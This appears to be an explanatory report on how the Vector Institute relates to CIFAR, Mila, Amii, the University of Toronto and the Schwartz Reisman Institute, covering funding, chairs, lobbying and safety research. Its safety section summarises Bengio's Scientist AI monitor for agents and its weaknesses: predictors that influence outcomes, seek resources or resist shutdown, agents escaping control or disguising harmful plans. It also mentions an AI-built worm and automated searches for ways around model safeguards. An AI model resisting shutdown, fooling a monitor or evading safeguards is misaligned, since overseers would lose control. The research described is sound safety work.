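# The Vector Institute's relations with CIFAR, Mila, Amii, the University of Toronto and Toronto AI companies

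## How federal funding ties Vector to CIFAR, Mila and Amii

The Vector Institute (Vector) is an independent non-profit institute for artificial intelligence (AI) research in Toronto. It opened in March 2017 with $135 million in commitments for its first five years from the federal government, the Province of Ontario and nearly 40 companies. By its own account, it works closely with partner universities but admits no students and grants no degrees, and a volunteer board from business, government and academia governs it. Canada's two other institutes with the same federal standing are Mila in Montréal and Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute) in Edmonton. The main link between the three is funding, much of which passes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that the federal government chose in 2017 to run its AI talent programme.

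Vector exists largely because Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, was in the city. He had worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, even when most of the field had given up on them. By 2016, large technology companies were paying heavily for people who understood neural networks. *The Vector Institute at five* (Balakrishnan, 2022) reports that Google had bought Hinton's small start-up after a US$44-million bidding war and that Toronto kept losing its graduates. In July 2016, Brendan Frey, an AI researcher and company founder who had long worked with Hinton, told a gathering of bankers and executives that one of his new PhD graduates was making a million dollars a year at Google.

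A small group began meeting every week across the hall from Hinton's office. Ed Clark, a retired chief executive of TD Bank, joined the effort that autumn and phoned the heads of some of the country's biggest companies and told them they had to sponsor it. The companies would get access to researchers they could not afford to hire one by one, and the researchers would get computers, stipends and a reason to stay. Clark still chairs the board. Hinton, whom Balakrishnan describes as the institute's chief scientific officer, judged it by whether graduate students had the space and resources to be productive, whether it brought new faculty positions in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and whether it helped industry in Toronto.

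Mila is roughly two decades older than Vector, and Amii is roughly one decade older. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, founded Mila. Amii's best-known scientist is Richard Sutton, who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022) credits the federal strategy with establishing "three new National AI Institutes", but only Vector was new. Mila and Amii already existed, and the strategy gave them the title and a new source of funding.

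CIFAR's role also predates the federal AI strategy. CIFAR (2025) makes the broad claim that it has been building AI research in Canada for more than 40 years. The part of that history that bears directly on Vector and Mila began in 2004, thirteen years before the strategy, when CIFAR started funding a small programme on neural networks. Hinton directed it and Bengio was a member, so CIFAR's funding let the founders of the Toronto and Montréal schools meet. The programme continues as Learning in Machines & Brains, and Bengio now chairs its advisory committee.

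### How a Canada CIFAR AI Chair works

The main instrument of that strategy is the Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which gives research money to a professor employed by a university. Ottawa gives the money to CIFAR. An institute nominates a researcher, and CIFAR then makes the appointment for five years and may renew it. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists Vector's two newcomers in the May 2026 round under "Nominations". Hemmadi (2026) explains in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that the chairs help institutes and universities pay for faculty and their labs. The chairs also support graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. To create a chair, Vector needs a university to employ the person and CIFAR to agree.

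The May round put $24 million into 42 chairs, an average of about $570,000 each, or $114,000 a year over a five-year term. That helps a lab but is far below the salary Frey described in 2016. Institutes can add their own money. Amii put $30 million into the University of Alberta to bring in 25 researchers, with CIFAR's support, according to the university's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026). This explains why Amii had 32 of the 42 chairs in the May round, while Mila and Vector had five each.

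A researcher's location does not determine which institute their chair belongs to. Jeff Clune and Danica Sutherland both teach at the University of British Columbia, but Clune's chair is with Vector and Sutherland's is with Amii. Yuhong Guo, a professor at Carleton University in Ottawa, holds an Amii chair and is also a Vector faculty affiliate, a looser category of membership.

The number of chairs at each institute is hard to establish. The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) lists 41 chairs among the institute's 57 faculty members, and the two May nominations would make 43. Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026) gives Amii's total as 32, but this counts only its chairs in the May round. CIFAR's directory lists at least 17 other Amii chairs, among them Alona Fyshe and Kevin Leyton-Brown, so Amii must have at least 49. That leaves at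 most about 50 for Mila.

The totals for the whole programme also disagree. Davidson gives 143 current chairs after the May round. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) gives "over 140" appointed chairs, presumably the same people, rounded down. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known as AI for All, promises to go from 130 chairs to nearly 200 and, one page later, counts over 150 researchers funded. The figure of over 150 is most likely cumulative and so includes people who have since left. The 130 looks like a count from before the May round, but that round had 22 new names, which would put the earlier total at 121. It may be an older rounded figure.

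The number of new chairs the government has promised depends on the starting count. BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reported roughly 70 more chairs, counting from 130. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* (2026) puts the base at 143, which makes the increase fewer than 60. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* reports that the first appointments under the new strategy, in November 2026, were six new chairs, two of them at McGill, and one renewal. If nobody has left since May, the total is now about 149.

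### Three rounds of federal money

The 2017 federal budget gave $125 million to CIFAR, which ran the chairs program and supported Vector, Mila and Amii. At this stage, the institutes received federal funding only through CIFAR.

The 2021 budget added $443.8 million and opened a second funding channel. The breakdown is in the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. CIFAR's share was $208 million over ten years, to 2030–31, for talent and research. A separate $60 million, up to $20 million for each institute over five years, was for turning research into commercial products and helping businesses adopt AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, administers this money, which does not pass through CIFAR. Another $40 million was for researchers' computing capacity and $8.6 million was for technical standards. Most of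 the remainder went to the Global Innovation Clusters, which support industrial projects. The 2024 Fall Economic Statement gave the institutes another $24 million for commercialization over three years from 2025–26.

CIFAR's share included $162.2 million for academic talent. The May 2026 round used up the last of it, five years before the ten-year cycle ends, because chairs appointed in 2026 run until 2031. Two weeks later, on June 4, the government published AI for All.

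Vector's accounts show how much one institute receives through the two federal channels. The figures below come from the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials* because its 2025–26 report has no income statement.

| Vector's revenue, $ million | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, talent and research (through CIFAR) | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Federal, commercialization (through the industry department) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
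| Industry partners | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Province of Ontario | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Investment income and other | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 35.3 | 36.9 |

The federal government is Vector's largest funder, providing $14.1 million, or 38% of revenue, in the later year. About a quarter of Vector's revenue comes through CIFAR. Ontario pays for core programmes, scholarships, the development of AI master's degrees and a health initiative. In the year to March 2025, Vector spent $5.9 million more than it took in. It spent nearly that much, $5.4 million, on the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment, a federal computing programme. Vector still had $48.4 million in net assets afterwards.

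Companies have kept funding Vector since its founding. In 2022 Vector announced that 24 of its founding sponsors would renew through 2027, for about $40 million. What sponsors get in return has been disputed. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer and no relation to Geoffrey, told Balakrishnan that Vector was in effect a publicly funded research lab for Google, Nvidia, Uber and other large foreign companies. Vector replied that sponsors get no rights to the intellectual property it creates, and that it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies on the list. This addresses the criticism about ownership better than the one about who benefits, since sponsors also pay for advice and access to people, and Google and Nvidia are both top-tier sponsors today.

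### The $434 million request

In July 2025, Vector, Mila, Amii and CIFAR made a joint proposal for $434 million to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. Hemmadi (2026) obtained the proposal through an access to information request and reported on it in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*. The proposal is the best available evidence of what all four bodies want, because they wrote it for the minister, not the public.

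The largest item, $186 million, would have extended the chairs programme to 2036. The proposal described a "global war for AI talent" and cited professors who had left Canadian universities for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It warned that after March 2026 Canada would "effectively have no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment." This was somewhat overstated, or at least early, since CIFAR still announced 22 new chairs that May. But that round used up the fund, and professors often start looking for a new post a year ahead, so Canada can lose recruits well before a funding gap begins.

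A further $75 million from an existing federal venture capital programme would have gone into a venture fund for companies that scientists start from their own research. The institutes would have picked the companies, with advice from a committee of investors. According to the proposal, the existing programme mostly backs later-stage investors, who have little incentive to work with very early, research-heavy firms.

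The four also asked for $108 million to renew the commercialization programmes and $65 million to administer and operate the strategy. To support the first request, they said that 1,856 firms had taken part and put in $37 million of their own, and that three-quarters of these firms reported productivity gains, cost savings or some other benefit. These figures deserve some caution because the firms were judging a programme they had chosen to join, and the institutes were citing the results to support a request for more money. The figures also do not show how the same firms would have done without help.

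The government left the proposal out of its November 2025 budget and worked on a new strategy instead. The request compares with AI for All as follows.

| Item | Request, July 2025 | AI for All, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | $186 million, to extend the programme to 2036 | Nearly 200 chairs; no sum stated |
| Venture fund | $75 million | No federal contribution stated |
| Commercialization | $108 million | $130 million |
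| Administration and operations | $65 million | No sum stated |
| Total | $434 million | No total stated |

Commercialization is the only item for which the institutes' request and the strategy's funding are both in dollars. The institutes got $130 million, which is $22 million more than they had asked for, but not all of the extra is available for what they requested because the total also has to cover a founders-in-residence scheme for new AI entrepreneurs. The strategy does not divide the money among the three institutes or set the number of years it covers, so Vector's annual share could be well above the present $5 million or close to it.

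AI for All gives a number of chairs but no budget for them. At the May round's average of $570,000 per term, about 57 additional chairs now and one further term for all 200 after 2031 would cost roughly $150 million, which is similar in scale to the $186 million the institutes requested. That average may be too low if competition for researchers pushes up the price, and AI for All sets no end date for the expansion. BetaKit reported commitments of over $200 million to the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute combined. The two sums in the strategy, $130 million for commercialization and $50 million for the safety institute, total $180 million, and BetaKit does not itemize the rest.

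The institutes seem to have got least from Ottawa on the venture fund. The AI for All strategy creates a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, but it is for established companies that need capital to expand, while the proposal was for early-stage companies. Mila had by then gone ahead with a private partner. The strategy praises the resulting Venture Scientist Fund but specifies no federal money for it.

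### Joint grants and separate programmes

The institutes' joint research is on a smaller scale than their joint lobbying. CIFAR pays for some of it through its AI Catalyst Grants, which support new collaborations. Of the six grants that CIFAR lists for 2024, two pair a Vector chair with a Mila chair. In one, Vered Shwartz of Vector and the University of British Columbia and Siva Reddy of Mila and McGill are testing how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots, serve people from different cultures. They start from the view that current models lean heavily towards the West, and aim to measure and then reduce this shortcoming. In the other, Wenhu Chen and Aishwarya Agrawal are working on generating images from instructions in more than one medium.

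None of the 2024 grants joins Vector to Amii, but one from the 2022–23 round did. It supported work by Rahul Krishnan of Vector and Russ Greiner of Amii on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that predicts how long it will be until an event such as a patient's death or relapse. In any study, some patients leave before the event happens, so the statistician knows only that it hadn't happened by then. Standard methods assume that leaving has nothing to do with a patient's prospects. If the sickest patients are the most likely to drop out, the predictions are too optimistic. Krishnan and Greiner set out to improve predictions when this assumption fails. Grants like these are stronger evidence of cooperation between individual professors, who might have found each other anyway, than of cooperation between the institutes.

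Computing also links the institutes. Under the federal computing programme, Vector runs Killarney, a computer cluster that serves AI researchers across Canada, including those in Edmonton and Montréal. Vector says the cluster tripled its computing capacity in a year.

Otherwise Vector and Amii have developed differently. Amii now teaches on a large scale. With support from Google's charitable arm, it trains more than 125,000 post-secondary students a year in AI skills through a consortium of 57 institutions, and it supplies learning kits to schoolteachers. It also has a federal grant to train energy workers, but the published figures conflict. AI for All gives $9 million and nearly 5,000 workers, while Amii gives $10.4 million and nearly 6,000. Vector's training is more advanced. It recognizes 28 master's programmes at 13 Ontario universities and awarded scholarships of $17,500 to 120 graduate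 students in 2025–26. It also supports about 294 start-ups through its FastLane programme and has a $3.5 million federal investment for HealthSpark, which helps companies build AI for health care.

All three institutes draw on the same federal funding line to help businesses adopt AI, so their work could easily overlap. AI for All, however, criticizes weak coordination, not duplicated work. The government wrote that Canada's research institutes, companies and data "don't yet move together as smoothly as they could", blamed the lack of any single force to connect them, and promised to review its innovation programmes so that they fit together better. CIFAR's statement of the same day describes CIFAR as the national hub that already aligns the strengths of the three institutes. Both accounts can be true, because CIFAR's authority covers talent and research, while the commercialization money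 has not passed through it since 2021.

AI literacy will be an early test of how the three institutes work together. The government has promised free basic training to all Canadians, and it intends to expand Amii's existing platform with help from all three instead of having each build its own. The Vector Institute's *Vector welcomes Canada's AI Strategy* (2026) singles out the literacy initiative for praise, though the initiative builds on Amii's platform.

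## Safety research at Vector, at Mila and at Bengio's LawZero

Vector and Mila both study AI safety, which covers harm from misuse and malfunction as well as the possible loss of human control over AI systems. In broad terms, Toronto tests existing models and Montréal tries to design a safer kind. The main public descriptions of the federal safety programme do not assign these roles. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) names Vector, Mila and Amii as collaborators and gives none of them a speciality. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) also treats the three as a group. The difference seems to come from where researchers work, above all from Bengio being in Montréal.

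### The federal safety programme at CIFAR

The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), an office in its industry department, in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. CAISI funds research in two streams. CIFAR runs one, a $27-million programme in which researchers propose their own projects. The National Research Council, the government's own research organization, runs the other, which consists of projects that the government directs. Its priorities include cybersecurity and national security. By late 2025 this second stream had 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves).

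The separation lets professors at Vector or Mila study what they think matters without a government brief. The separation is only partial, because the National Research Council sits with CIFAR and the three institutes on the expert council that guides CIFAR's programme.

The co-directors of CIFAR's programme are Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at Vector and the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis of Mila and the Université de Montréal. CIFAR planned to take the programme's first priorities from an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led.

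CIFAR has announced four rounds of projects. In June 2025 it gave ten projects $100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). That November it gave two larger teams $700,000 each over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). These grants bring the 2025 total to $2.4 million for 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

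The February 2026 round funded four projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Each received $165,000 for one year as part of an international effort led by the UK AI Security Institute (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March, eight projects from the social sciences and humanities shared a little over $1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The counts below use the affiliations that CIFAR published. One project from June 2025 counts for both Mila and Amii.

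| Round | Projects | Funding | Vector | Mila | Amii | No institute listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | $1 million | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| November 2025 | 2 | $1.4 million | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 4 | $660,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 8 | Over $1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | Over $4 million | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The three institutes take part in nearly the same number of projects, but the projects involving Vector are worth the most, roughly half of the $4 million, because both large teams include researchers from Vector and none from Mila or Amii. One team is building a free tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence. The other is studying how language models treat speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, whose ordinary speech the models often misclassify as abuse. Only two of the six members of each team belong to Vector, so its actual share of the money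 is smaller.

Sixteen months after the launch, the $4 million is about 15% of CIFAR's $27 million. CIFAR may also be supporting safety work in other ways. In its review of 2025, it credits Mila's AI Safety Studio and Vector's evaluation of 11 AI models, neither of which is on the published grant lists. But Vector released its evaluation two months before CIFAR announced any grants, so the review may have included work that the institutes were doing anyway.

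The subjects of the grants aren't clearly divided between the institutes either. Sheila McIlraith of Vector is developing formal rules for AI agents that people can also read. A system might extract these rules from something like a company's training manual. Bengio, at Mila, is looking for the hidden reasons behind a language model's output so that he can build a monitor for AI agents. Both researchers want to stop agents from doing harm. Gauthier Gidel of Mila is automating the search for ways around a model's safeguards, which is close to Papernot's field. The grants would probably overlap less if the institutes had agreed to split the work.

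### Testing models in Toronto

In April 2025 Vector's engineering staff published the *State of Evaluation Study*, which evaluated 11 leading language models. Five were open models, which anyone can download, from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Toronto company Cohere. The other six were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The engineers ran the models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some consisted of single questions, for example in biology. Others required a model to complete a job in a series of steps, sometimes with tools such as a web browser. Two Vector professors had built some of the best known of these benchmarks. Wenhu Chen developed MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and MMMU, which combines text with images. Victor Zhong developed OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

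Closed models did better overall, though DeepSeek's R1 was competitive on most tests. The models usually did worse on questions about images when the questions weren't multiple-choice. All 11 models struggled with open-ended planning and did poorly at software engineering without extra software built around them for the purpose. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest at multi-step tasks. They also refused more harmful requests than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

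These results are now mainly of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced the ones in the study. The finding on software engineering is long out of date. Zhong warned at the time that evaluations age quickly and need continual upkeep. The refusal scores are also limited because they measure how a model responds when someone openly asks for help with something harmful, which is weak evidence about whether it would do harm that nobody asked for.

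Vector also had a possible conflict of interest, since Cohere and Google sponsor it. But it published the code and the results, so outsiders could check them, and the models it singled out for praise came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The code may well stay useful longer than the rankings, because Vector's engineers helped the UK AI Security Institute develop Inspect Evals, a free collection of safety tests that other researchers can run on newer models.

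Papernot's lab works more like an attacker. In June 2026 it showed how to use freely available AI models to build a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next. The worm changes its strategy as it spreads, takes over machines and steals their computing power. The team published the work to give defenders a head start, because it believed others were already developing such worms in secret.

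That September Papernot argued for independent testing of powerful models before their release, because outsiders can't see how a company's model works and have to take its safety on trust (Pinto, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). According to Papernot, cryptographic methods could let a company prove facts about its model without revealing trade secrets, but they cost too much to use at scale. In the meantime, he wants universities to test models in contained environments and publish what they find. He argues that companies would gain credibility and governments could rely on the findings without anyone suspecting interference.

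The difficulty with this scheme is getting access to the models. Papernot's lab needed nobody's permission to experiment with free models, but a university can test an unreleased commercial model only if the company hands it over. A company that does so voluntarily can also stop, or choose a friendlier tester. Universities would probably need a legal right of access for the scheme to work on the models that matter most. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed a public letter in September asking for stronger oversight of the leading AI companies.

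In Vector's 2025 study, David Duvenaud, another Vector professor, calls independent public evaluations a public good. This is a fair description. Everyone benefits from a public evaluation, so no single company has much reason to pay for one, which may explain why there are too few.

### Scientist AI in Montréal

Mila's AI Safety Studio works on the risks that companion chatbots already pose and on safeguards for vulnerable users. Bengio's main project concerns future systems, and he pursues it at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in June 2025.

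The idea comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the usual ways of training AI can give it goals that nobody chose. A system trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, including the drive to survive. A system rewarded for results may learn that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal. A very capable agent with such goals could escape human control. The paper does not estimate the probability of this, but argues that a risk so severe calls for precaution even when its likelihood is unknown.

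Their alternative, which they named Scientist AI, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part produces theories that could explain the data, and another weighs those theories to answer questions, giving each answer as a probability. Scientist AI could help human scientists and oversee agents. Before an agent acts, it would estimate the probability that the action causes a particular harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The system would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole.

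*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a three-stage process by which such a system could stay honest.

1. **Labelling the data.** A sentence such as "this bridge is safe" goes in as a record that a certain author wrote it on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as plain facts. The system then has to work out for itself how likely it is that the bridge is safe, when it might otherwise repeat what people tend to say.
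2. **Training the predictor.** For a question *y* in a context *x*, the predictor learns to approximate P(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and a fixed body of data *D*.
3. **Checking before release.** The system compares the odds of harm if it gives an answer with the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if log(odds with the answer) − log(odds without it) is greater than a threshold α.

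Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 100 if it answers. The odds rise about tenfold, a difference of 2.3 in natural logarithms. With α set at 2, the system would withhold the answer.

The main objection is that a system that learns to predict well may also learn to influence what it predicts. If a forecast that a bank will fail sets off a run that makes the bank fail, training that rewards accuracy could reward the system for causing the failure. A capable system might also seek resources or resist being shut down, since doing so would help it make accurate predictions.

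Bengio and his co-authors reply that a system can learn this only if it receives the results of its answers during training. They therefore forbid such feedback. Training uses only the fixed data, and developers may not choose between versions of the system by how well each version's answers turned out in use. The predictor can still forecast what would follow from an answer, but training never favours it for causing one outcome rather than another.

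Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper proves a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The authors argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, which is very unlikely by chance. They argue that C is small because training has no signal that points towards harm. The proof doesn't establish how small either number is, so the strength of the guarantee depends on these less formal arguments.

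The reply is a good answer to the claim that any accurate predictor must end up manipulating people, but it is less reassuring about an actual product. The ban on feedback is a rule for developers, and a company that followed it would have to give up a common way of improving its products. The paper also states requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished method for doing it.

The more serious gap is in the oversight of agents. The guarantee does not cover questions designed to fool the predictor, and a dangerous agent might well describe a harmful plan so that it looks harmless. It also does not cover honest mistakes or dangers that the data give too little information to recognize. It therefore makes sense to combine Scientist AI with other checks that are partly independent of it, as *AI Safety* recommends.

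### LawZero's money and its ties to Mila and Vector

SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that LawZero began with 15 staff and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. LawZero later put its total funding above US$35 million. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* mentions a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero intends to use to train and test the main components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026).

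In September, Canada and Germany announced a far larger sum in joint funding for LawZero. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) describes the money as secured, but LawZero (2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" $300 million, so the final amount could be lower. It is meant to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. The full amount would be eleven times what CIFAR has for its safety programme and about eight times Vector's annual revenue. The federal government's largest commitment to AI safety is therefore to an organization outside the three national institutes.

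LawZero is a non-profit separate from Mila, but it grew out of Mila and the two still share people. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI has 13 authors, 12 of whom gave Mila as an affiliation. The July 2026 paper has 16 authors, of whom ten gave LawZero and three gave Mila, and all three also belong to LawZero. Bengio was Mila's scientific director when CAISI began, but Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists Hugo Larochelle in that post. Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, describes Bengio as Mila's founder and scientific adviser.

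There is no sign of a formal link between Vector and LawZero, and no author on either paper lists Vector as an affiliation. The closest connection is through CIFAR. In the week LawZero launched, the CIFAR programme that Papernot co-directs gave Bengio $100,000 for his work on monitoring agents.

### Hinton's warnings and Vector's emphasis on adoption

Hinton's public position is closer to Bengio's than to Vector's institutional position. In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and more than 400 colleagues, including dozens of Canadian academics, called for developers to deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*).

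Hinton also co-wrote a paper about a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress runs out of control. Alan Chan, the paper's lead co-author, told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that companies had often not put safeguards in place for the models they use internally. If Chan is right, tests before public release, like those Papernot proposes, would come too late to address some of the risk.

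Vector presents safety mostly as a way to help organizations use AI with confidence. When it announced its evaluation of the 11 models, the Vector Institute (2025) stressed that independent expertise lets organizations adopt AI safely, and pointed to the protected environment where its industry partners can try models. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* describes a similar view at CAISI, that safety is a "prerequisite" for adoption.

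The two positions are compatible as long as making a system safer also makes people more willing to use it, but they conflict when the safe choice is to restrict a system or not to build it. Vector has a financial reason to prefer safety work that helps adoption, since companies provide about a quarter of its revenue and Ottawa pays it separately to promote commercial use. This doesn't seem to have kept its professors from harder questions. Gillian Hadfield is studying how AI agents could learn to reason about human norms, and Zhijing Jin is looking for provable limits on harmful behaviour when several agents work together.

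Mila, Bengio's old institute, receives the same kind of federal money for commercialization, so it is under similar pressure. LawZero says it is a non-profit so that it can stay "insulated from market and government pressures". It may stay insulated from market pressures, but two governments are now by far its largest backers, so its insulation from government pressures will depend on the conditions attached to their money.

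## Vector, the University of Toronto and the Schwartz Reisman Institute

Nicolas Papernot, David Duvenaud and Sheila McIlraith do safety research at Vector, but the University of Toronto employs them. All three also hold posts at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), which the university created in 2019 to study how new technologies affect society and how to govern them. Overlaps like this are common because Vector depends on universities for its professors and students.

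### Employment, students and inventions

In *Vector Institute*, the University of Toronto calls itself a founding partner of Vector. Balakrishnan says that Meric Gertler, then the university's president, and professors such as Richard Zemel helped set up Vector. But the university does not own Vector, and the federal government deals with Vector directly. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* names Vector as the legal recipient of federal money for a research computing cluster.

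Vector has recently given the university more credit. In May 2026, its short account of its founding mentioned only governments and industry partners. The current version adds that Vector rests on the scientific work of Hinton and "fellow faculty members from the University of Toronto".

A Vector faculty member is typically a professor who supervises graduate students at a university. The university employs the professor, admits the students and grants their degrees. Vector calls its closest researchers Faculty Members and a larger group with looser ties Faculty Affiliates. According to the Vector Institute, members get priority on its computers, desks for themselves and their labs, and the right to supervise postdoctoral fellows within Vector. Affiliates can also use the computers and facilities. They attend workshops and sometimes work with sponsors. The Vector Institute's *Faculty Members*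 also lists help from engineers who turn research into working software.

Computing may be the most valuable of these benefits. Sanja Fidler, who helped found Vector and now also leads AI research at Nvidia, told Balakrishnan that academics at the university had been very short of it because servers cost so much. By 2022 Vector had pooled more than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. On a page meant to attract other researchers, Colin Raffel, a Toronto professor, says that Vector's computers and research community made moving to the city "an incredible opportunity". Though promotional, his comment is consistent with Fidler's account.

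Vector also gives scholarships to students it doesn't teach, and more than 800 have received one since 2018. One of them, Yixiu He, is a master's student at Western University who analyses lung images to predict how asthma patients will respond to treatment. The scholarship helped her commit to the research full time.

In one programme for sponsors, companies meet Vector researchers individually for advice on a specific problem. Vector arranged 32 such meetings in the year to March 2022. In 2025–26 it ran 17 joint projects with sponsors.

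The ownership of inventions is less clear than employment. Vector told Balakrishnan that "any IP created at Vector is Vector's". This is easy to apply to software that Vector's own engineers write, but harder when a professor develops an idea partly in a university lab and partly on Vector's computers, since universities have their own rules about what their employees invent. Vector was explaining why its sponsors would not own the results, and its statement doesn't settle how it would divide ownership with a university.

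The boundary could become harder to draw. The Vector Institute (2025) wants to recruit through "collaborative appointments" with research institutions and companies. If a researcher with such a post invents something, a university, a company and Vector could all have an interest in it.

### Vector beyond the University of Toronto

The Vector Institute's 2025–26 annual report lists 22 affiliated institutions, of which 15 are universities and seven are hospitals or health research organizations. All are in Ontario except Dalhousie University in Halifax and the University of British Columbia. Vector's *Who we work with* lists 30 names, including the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, but some are organizations with which Vector's researchers only collaborate.

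Hospitals have patients and medical data that a computer science department doesn't. A team at Toronto's University Health Network, including Vector affiliate Chris McIntosh, used smartwatch data to predict heart failure up to a week ahead. Vector also worked with Unity Health Toronto and other partners on a model that predicts which people with diabetes will develop foot complications after leaving hospital. The model shows doctors which factors raise a patient's risk, so they can judge whether the prediction makes sense.

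Toronto still has by far the largest share of the faculty. Vector's current list names 57 members without giving their universities, but other sources from Vector, SRI, CIFAR and the universities give the employers of 40 of them. Of these, 24 are at Toronto, five at the University of Waterloo and four at the University of British Columbia. Toronto's share of the whole list is therefore at least 42%, and probably about half. Vector's own sources sometimes give conflicting affiliations. Its annual report lists Hassan Ashtiani at McMaster University, while *Faculty Members* lists him at Toronto.

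The University of Toronto is less dominant in other parts of Vector. It has only three of the master's programmes that Vector recognizes, compared with five at Queen's University, and all three are in health or management. Vector also appointed a University of Guelph professor, Graham Taylor, as research director, according to Guelph's *Artificial intelligence institute names U of G engineering prof research director*.

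Vector reports 14 new faculty members for 2025–26, but 13 of them were affiliates whom it promoted. Only Marina Meila of Waterloo had not been an affiliate. Vector's whole research community numbers 1,488 people, of whom 1,176 are graduate or undergraduate students.

### The Schwartz Reisman Institute and the campus of the same name

SRI began with a gift from the Canadian entrepreneurs Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, which Lie puts at $100 million. The gift also helped pay for the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus, so SRI did not have the whole sum to spend on research.

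The university planned the 750,000-square-foot campus for AI scientists, biomedical researchers and start-ups. Vector began in Toronto's MaRS Discovery District and moved to the campus's West Tower in 2024. Its address therefore includes the donors' names, but Vector is not part of SRI. In 2021, SRI was also planning to move into the complex.

Unlike Vector, SRI is part of the university. Its *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) describes a Council of Deans, appointed by the university's president, which chooses the director and approves the strategy and budget. The first director was Gillian Hadfield. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019) emphasized her background in law and economics. The current director, David Lie, is a computer security expert and a Vector affiliate. SRI's *Who We Are* lists Hinton as strategic adviser.

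SRI's founders wanted people from different fields to work on the same problems. Its first research leads came from computer science, engineering, law, philosophy, biology and political science, and they met regularly for several months to learn how the others saw AI. The 2021 plan argued that ordinary legislation was too slow for AI. Among other things, it proposed a market of private auditors that would check AI systems for problems such as bias, under rules that democratic governments set.

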